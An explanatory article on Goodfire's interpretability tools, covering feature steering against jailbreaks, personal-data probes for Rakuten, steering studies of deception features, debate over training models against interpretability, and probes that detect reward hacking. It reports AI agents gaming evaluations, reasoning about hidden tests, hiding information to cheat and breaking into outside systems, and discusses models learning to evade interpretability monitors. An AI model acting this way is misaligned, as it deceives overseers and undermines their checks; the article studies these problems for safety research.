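The method beat the equivalent shift on raw activations on all four models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, and its advantage was especially clear on types of attack that were not in its training data. On Llama, it was about as safe as latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and it preserved more of the model's usefulness. On the other three models, latent adversarial training was safer. The main drawback of the autoencoder method was worse instruction following, while exam accuracy held up on three of the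 four models.

Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts did poorly because they edited only a handful of features and may have trusted automatic labels too much. Their defence often needed tens or hundreds of features. When they removed both token matching and the statistical test, the model became safe but lost most of its usefulness. An Ember user could have approximated the method with contrast, but searching the labels for "refusal" and turning up the top result would have been much closer to what damaged Phi-3 Mini.

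An autoencoder may also offer some protection without any steering. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted pretrained autoencoders into models from four families and reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by up to a factor of five. The loss in ordinary performance depended on the layer. They attribute the protection to the sparse code acting as a bottleneck, which disrupts the internal structure that these attacks exploit. Goodfire's preview software added the reconstruction error back, which leaves an unedited activation unchanged, so a system built that way would not get this benefit.

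### A leaked email address and a soft drink

Mark Bissell of Goodfire demonstrated two other uses at a 2025 engineering conference. In the first, he gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address (Bissell, 2025, *Why you should care about AI interpretability*). The model agreed, but gave it to him as soon as he asked.

Bissell then selected the word "confidential" and looked at the features associated with it. They concerned professionalism, taking matters seriously, and sensitive or protected information. When he raised the sensitive-information feature by about 60%, the model refused to disclose the address.

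This is a good illustration of debugging with features, since the labels suggested a specific change to try, but it is weak evidence that the edit works as a privacy control. Bissell showed the model refusing one question and did not measure how often the edit worked, whether rephrasing the question would defeat it, or whether the model also began to withhold harmless information. The address also remained in the conversation, where the model could still read it. Removing personal data before it reaches the model avoids this problem.

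The second demonstration used a "dynamic prompt", an instruction that the software inserts while the model is writing. Bissell's program monitored a feature for beverages and consumer brands. When the feature became active, the program inserted an instruction saying that the model was an assistant for Coca-Cola and should recommend the company's drinks. Asked what goes well with pizza, the model began with a general introduction, then recommended Coca-Cola when it got to soft drinks. Bissell guessed that it would otherwise have suggested a generic cola, but he did not show the reply without the insertion.

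Dynamic prompts use a feature only as a detector and rely on inserted text to change the model's behaviour. This suits Goodfire's labels, which describe when a feature is active, and avoids the loss of coherence that came with many feature edits. The developer still has to choose a good trigger, and the model may not follow the inserted instruction, just as it did not follow Bissell's request for confidentiality.

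### Three features and a decision tree

Features can also be used to classify text without steering the model. In the launch announcement, Goodfire described a decision tree (a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests) for judging the sentiment of financial news. The tree used three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was 75% accurate. A person can read the whole tree and see why it reached a decision.

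Goodfire said early tests suggested its approach was faster and cheaper than fine-tuning or prompting with examples, but it gave no accuracy figures for those methods or any other baseline. Without such figures, or the share of each class in the test data, it is hard to judge whether 75% is good.

Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, an earlier notebook for Llama 3 8B, shows how such a tree could be built. Goodfire used contrast on 100 positive and 100 negative news items to collect 85 candidate features, then tried all 98,770 combinations of three. The best combination had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) of 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Its features were "Currency symbols and abbreviations", "Ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts" and "Suppressed or internalized negative emotions".

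Even 69% is probably too high. Goodfire trained each tree on half of the examples and scored it on the other half, but it also used those scores to pick the best of nearly 100,000 candidates, so some of the best tree's success is likely to be luck. Some of the examples used to choose the 85 features were also used to test the trees. The notebook left out neutral news, which would have made the task harder. The best pair of features also had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the best three. The announced 75% came from a different model and different features, so these flaws may not apply to it.

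### Detecting personal data for Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a system for filtering personal information out of messages to Rakuten's AI agents before further processing. The messages were in English and Japanese, and the most important requirement was high recall, meaning that the system should catch a large share of the personal data. Goodfire could not train on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it used synthetic examples. The detector therefore had to work on data unlike its training data.

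Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar", a small model that reads the messages alongside the main model. It passed the layer 12 activations through an autoencoder's encoder, and a probe then classified each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Goodfire compared this with probes on the raw activations, with "attention probes" on both the raw activations and the encoder's output, and with DeBERTa, a smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task.

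The feature probe had the best recall of all the probes on real messages, and its performance fell much less from synthetic to real data than the ordinary raw-activation probe's did. The feature probe tied with DeBERTa when Goodfire required the exact boundaries of each name or address, but DeBERTa did better when catching at least half of the item was enough. The looser measure matters for a filter because an item that fails it has gone mostly or entirely undetected.

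The advantage over prompting was much larger. When prompted to find the personal data, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 51%, while the probe reached 96% with the same model. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but the probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire gives the lower figure as 15 in a shorter account. A probe on raw activations would save about as much, so the savings are a reason to use probes but not a reason to use sparse autoencoders.

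Goodfire recommended probes over fine-tuning mainly for their flexibility. Once a company runs a sidecar, it can add detectors for other things with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones. Rakuten deployed the feature probes, which Goodfire described as the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's language-model guardrails. Bissell presented Rakuten as a user of Ember, but the autoencoder Rakuten used was not one of the two in Ember's public catalogue. Goodfire had trained it on English and Japanese web text, at a different layer and with about half as many features.

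### Do features beat raw activations?

The result surprised Goodfire because most earlier work had suggested the opposite. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it was giving such research lower priority. According to Goodfire's summary of that work, probes on features generalised less well to unfamiliar data than probes on raw activations, whereas Goodfire found the reverse for Rakuten.

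Goodfire replied with four possible explanations. Its shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than those in earlier studies. Its autoencoder had 8 features for each dimension of the residual stream, while most earlier ones had 32. It classified single tokens, while DeepMind classified whole prompts. Much of its data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

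Goodfire's follow-up tests partly support the last explanation. On data like the training set, feature probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed setting but not in English alone. But when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, feature probes were generally better even in English. The Rakuten result therefore looks like a real exception under difficult conditions, and it does not contradict DeepMind's finding for clean English data.

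In 2024, Anthropic had found nearly the reverse of the Rakuten pattern. On a biology classification task, features did best on synthetic data, while raw activations did slightly better on a dataset Anthropic called "human". Features were also useful for reasons other than accuracy, because researchers could spot accidental patterns in the synthetic training data by looking at which features a classifier relied on. Goodfire mentions the same benefit and says the features in its Rakuten probe were easy to interpret, though it did not publish that analysis.

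Features sometimes do worse than raw activations on tasks involving hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, according to the programme notes for a later interview with Goodfire's staff on Latent Space, an AI podcast.

### Why one autoencoder may not suit both uses

Steering and classification use different halves of an autoencoder. A classifier needs only the encoder's output, $h$, and the Rakuten system did not use the decoder. Steering adds columns of the decoder matrix to the residual stream, so adding those columns must have useful effects.

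This helps explain why Goodfire expected the two uses to work best with different designs. A wide autoencoder tends to split a concept into many narrow features. Someone steering the model would have to find and adjust all of them, whereas a classifier can combine hundreds of features and may benefit from the finer distinctions. Steering also limits the choice of layer, because an edit must come late enough for the concept to have formed and early enough for the remaining layers to act on it. A classifier can read the activations at whichever layer the information is clearest.

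The Rakuten system does not fit this expectation well, since its classifier used a fairly narrow autoencoder at a middle layer. Goodfire now suspects that splitting also harms classifiers when training data is scarce, presumably because each narrow feature appears in too few examples. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen saw signs that autoencoders with either low or high sparsity can work. The best design may therefore depend on the data and the task as much as on whether the goal is to steer or to classify.

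### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Outside researchers also used Ember to study how Llama behaves. Haize Labs steered features to look for weaknesses in models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), from the company AE Studio, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing. They then asked whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. While it answered, they used Goodfire's interface to change features labelled as deception or role-play.

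In the main test, they changed two to four of these features at once. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when the features were turned down to between −0.6 and −0.4, and in 16% when they were turned up by the same amounts. If the claims were only role-play, turning the features down should have made them less common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

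The same edits produced no claims of experience after three control prompts, including one that asked for ideas about consciousness. The edits also had little systematic effect on violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages, which counts against the idea that they simply switched that training off. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. The researchers took this as a sign that the features track honesty in general.

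That last inference is doubtful. Both models in the comparison were steered, so the gap could come from damage caused by turning the features up. O'Brien and colleagues saw Phi-3 Mini's TruthfulQA accuracy fall from 65% to 54% when they turned up a refusal feature. The feature labels are also a reason for doubt, since turning down deception features did not stop the same Llama model from lying in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game. The features that Berg and colleagues edited may push the model towards certain ways of talking about itself without controlling whether it is honest.

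The experiment shows that these directions influence the answer under this prompt, but not that the model relies on them when nobody is steering it. Turning a feature down to −0.6 goes beyond removing it and pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, into a state that the model might never reach by itself. Llama also learned from human writing about inner experience, so it could claim to have such experience without treating the claim as role-play, a possibility that Berg and colleagues acknowledge. They do not present their results as direct evidence of consciousness, and a change in how often a model makes a claim cannot establish that the claim is true.

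## The closing of the public service and Goodfire's commercial bet

Goodfire is betting that developers will pay to understand and change how their models work internally. Ho made the case in July 2025 in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, citing a version of ChatGPT that had become sycophantic. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt "off". Ho argued that with good interpretability tools, they might have traced this impression to a specific change in behaviour and found its cause before the release. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho also argued that interpretability would become critical as AI took on more important roles in society.

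Such tools need access to a model's activations, which a company that only rents ChatGPT through an interface doesn't have. Goodfire's potential customers are therefore companies that train their own models or adapt open ones. Among these, the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, have the most money to spend.

### From a Llama interface to a private platform

When Ember launched in December 2024, the name referred to a hosted interface to two Llama models. By April 2025, Goodfire was using it much more broadly. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* called Ember the company's flagship platform and described it as "universal, model-agnostic". Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round, and Anthropic was among the other investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets"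 for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

A sparse autoencoder works only for the model and layer it was trained on, so Goodfire presumably used "model-agnostic" to mean that it would build a new catalogue of features for each model. It did so for an image generator in May 2025 with Paint with Ember, which let people paint with concepts from inside the model. It had also worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on the DNA model Evo 2. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, said in the funding announcement that Goodfire's tools had helped to extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, but he did not name any of them.

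In February 2026 Goodfire retired the public interface and kept Ember as a platform for selected partners. On 5 February, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors this time, although the list ended with "others". Including the 2024 seed round, Goodfire had raised about $207 million in total.

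That announcement described the company's platform as a "model design environment" and did not mention Ember. Goodfire used the platform for its own research and shared it with customers, including the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. Its two purposes were designing models deliberately and discovering things that scientific models have learned but scientists don't yet know. Goodfire's main example of such a discovery was a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which it found by studying a model from the company Prima Mente.

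Goodfire does not appear to have given a public reason for closing the interface. The most likely explanation is that the service no longer suited the business. Goodfire said it would "engage deeply and selectively" with teams building frontier or high-stakes systems, and those teams need tools for their own models. Llama 3.3 was more than a year old by then, and keeping a 70-billion-parameter model available costs money even when few people use it. Auto Steer's poor test results may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

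### What Silico does

Goodfire's current product is Silico. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, it combines the company's interpretability methods with a workspace for training and debugging models. It also includes a "model neuroscientist", an AI agent that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. This agent could now do some of the work that Ember users did by hand, such as looking for features and trying them out.

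Silico is meant to show whether a model's predictions rest on real understanding or on accidental patterns in the data. For example, a biology model might have learned to recognise which laboratory a sample came from. A "health check" looks for problems inside the model, such as undertraining or features that have collapsed into one another. Developers can then change the training data, the training objective or the architecture.

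The customers are companies that train or fine-tune models for language, life sciences, robotics and vision. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a downloadable macOS version for individual researchers, an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure, and some consulting. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* provides for individual order forms, and prospective users have to request access. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that giving a diffusion model feedback from its own internals yielded about 30% more viable candidate materials.

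Silico seems to keep only part of Ember's feature editing. It still breaks a model into interpretable features, and Goodfire still advertises "targeted interventions". But the product page does not mention Auto Steer, feature search or conditional edits, and most of the changes it describes alter how a model is trained. Unlike an edit in Ember, a change made in training becomes part of the model. This makes a successful change more useful but also makes mistakes harder to reverse.

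### Choosing what a model learns

In February 2026, McGrath explained this shift in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each training example teaches the model and choose which lessons to keep, an approach he calls intentional design.

His illustration uses a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a training text has $T$ tokens. Let $h_{t,i}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$, $d_i$ the feature's direction, and $g_t$ the gradient in the residual stream at that token, which describes how a small change there would affect the training loss. The score for feature $i$ is:

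$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

A score far from zero means learning from this text would affect the feature strongly. McGrath's example is a text of basic maths written in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. The scores separate these two effects and reveal others that nobody intended, such as more encouraging language and more phrases beginning with "So". A developer who wrote "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" could then have the software leave out the features with pirate labels.

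Simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. McGrath wrote that other algorithms succeed, but the essay does not describe any in detail. The approach also relies on automatic feature labels, which could be poor guides to steering in Ember.

For its first, simpler demonstration, Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Goodfire reported that this halved hallucinations. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath, the same probe also steered the model while it was running. Goodfire therefore still used runtime steering, but with a probe for one behaviour instead of a user's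 search through a catalogue of features.

### Does training on interpretability spoil it as a check?

Many safety researchers want to use interpretability as an independent test. A model could behave well in every evaluation because it has learned what evaluators want to see, and inspecting its internals might expose this. They fear that a model trained to satisfy an interpretability tool will learn to evade the tool and keep the bad behaviour. Some call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

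In February 2026, Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* whether the company was doing this. Benson noted that choosing among parts of a gradient is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but did not know whether the difference mattered. A commenter replied that it would matter only if Goodfire could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise training would push the unwanted behaviour into the parts nobody understands. This objection applies to sparse autoencoders because of their reconstruction error.

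Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research of this kind in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. Developers already optimise models against imperfect measures of good behaviour, and Nanda saw no reason in principle to treat internals differently. Because interpretability is a collection of methods, training against one might leave others intact. He also doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to be a test that anyone should rely on.

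A commenter answered that the order of the checks matters. If a developer trains on a model's behaviour, its written reasoning can still serve as a check, and if that fails, its internals can. But if a developer trains on the internals and the warning signs disappear, no further check remains. The commenter also expected labs to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide. Nanda agreed that researchers should test for this, and thought repeatedly retraining a probe during a run was especially risky because it puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable.

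Goodfire gave both an experimental and a strategic reply. In the hallucination work, the probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which the model in training could affect only through the text it wrote. McGrath reported that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself. This is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins a probe, but it covers only one behaviour, and a model could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses.

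The strategic reply was to use some interpretability methods for training and different ones for testing. Training happens constantly, so its methods must use little compute, but the examination before release can be slow and thorough. McGrath suggested sparse autoencoders for training. For testing, he suggested AI agents that investigate the model, or language models that answer questions about its activations. He acknowledged that this was still hypothetical. The most successful methods so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so several of them might fail at once on a model that learned to violate those assumptions.

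Some critics also worried about Goodfire's business model. In the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, one critic gave some weight to Goodfire's statement that it did not expect its techniques to be used to train frontier models, but hesitated to rely on it. The critic asked how else the company would become profitable. Nanda thought intentional design was one of several directions and "not crucial to their profitability", and said McGrath had confirmed this. But investors had just valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and the frontier labs were the obvious source of revenue on that scale.

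### Catching models that cheat

In September 2026 Goodfire published work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. Frontier labs urgently wanted to solve this problem. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its broad definition included copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, as well as recognising an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests. The figures therefore do not mean that the models stole answers or tampered with the grading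 in most attempts.

To find a signal inside the models, Goodfire used simple synthetic examples of code and compared the average activations of two groups:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

It then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described an image model that had hidden information in its output to help it cheat. The direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general, not just in the code used to find it.

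These passages discuss cheating rather than show it happening. Ember's deception features were hard to interpret for the same reason. The stronger evidence comes from the agents' own attempts at tasks. Goodfire reported that its probes detected reward hacking in these attempts, worked well beyond their training data, and caught cases missed by a language model that read the agents' written reasoning. Probes are also much cheaper than having a second model read every transcript.

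Finding the direction does not require a sparse autoencoder, since subtracting one average from another is enough. The choice of method fits the results on Gemma, where it had steered models better than autoencoder features did. It departs from the Rakuten system, which Goodfire had built on features a year earlier.

Goodfire suggested using the probes to pause training runs and to find broken or impossible tasks, which encourage cheating. Neither use requires rewarding the model for satisfying the probe. But Goodfire is also studying how to stop models from learning to cheat, and if it uses the probes as a reward, the dispute over such training would apply again. Nanda had named reward hacking as a case where this training might damage researchers' ability to detect deception in general.

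### A product without sparse autoencoders?

Goodfire's doubts about its original method had been growing. In February, McGrath wrote that the field relied heavily on tools such as sparse autoencoders, although models also arrange concepts in curved shapes that these tools capture poorly. By March, he was describing a broader move towards studying this geometry. In October, Cammarata argued that individual neurons are mostly readable after all, estimating that roughly 90% of those in one open model have a single main function if positive and negative activations count separately.

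If Cammarata is right, much of what Ember did would become simpler. Neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train them separately, choose how many there should be, or deal with reconstruction error. Goodfire's trained autoencoders would also be worth less commercially, since anyone with a model's weights has its neurons. The labels would still have value, and so would the software for recording activations and running experiments on very large models.

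Explaining a model through its neurons still has drawbacks. Measurements by inneratom-ai suggest that larger models use many more neurons on each token, so an explanation of a single answer could be too long for a person to follow even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder gives a shorter description but leaves something out. Neurons also make up only part of each layer, and the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, needs a separate explanation.

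This argument applies less to Silico than it did to Ember. Ember's search, inspection and steering worked on one fixed set of autoencoder features, so adopting a better unit of analysis would have meant rebuilding the catalogue. Silico's customers buy answers about their own models, and Goodfire can change the method it uses to produce them. McGrath wrote that the company was "not attached to any individual technique". That is sensible while the science is unsettled, but it leaves customers with no stable method to evaluate and makes the company's judgement a larger part of what they pay for.

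Cammarata's work also drew particular interest from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had once worked at OpenAI.

### Talks with OpenAI and a place inside it

The talks began in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's November article *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it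 could be more valuable otherwise. It is unclear whether that meant worth more money or more useful to the world.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four organisations that would place staff inside OpenAI. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment.

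Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's, although OpenAI presents the programme as independent assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by contrast, will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work but welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire is an unusual choice of assessor because one of its investors, Anthropic, is OpenAI's rival.

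Other critics objected to the terms of the whole programme. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

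The agreement brings Goodfire's tools into frontier training nine months after the company said it did not expect them to be used there. Monitoring a training run does not by itself train the model against a probe. But if OpenAI keeps changing its training until Goodfire's tools stop flagging problems, the process still favors, to some degree, a model that those tools don't flag, though more slowly and through human decisions. McGrath proposed testing the finished model with methods that played no part in its training, which would be one way to find out whether the problem was gone or only harder to detect.
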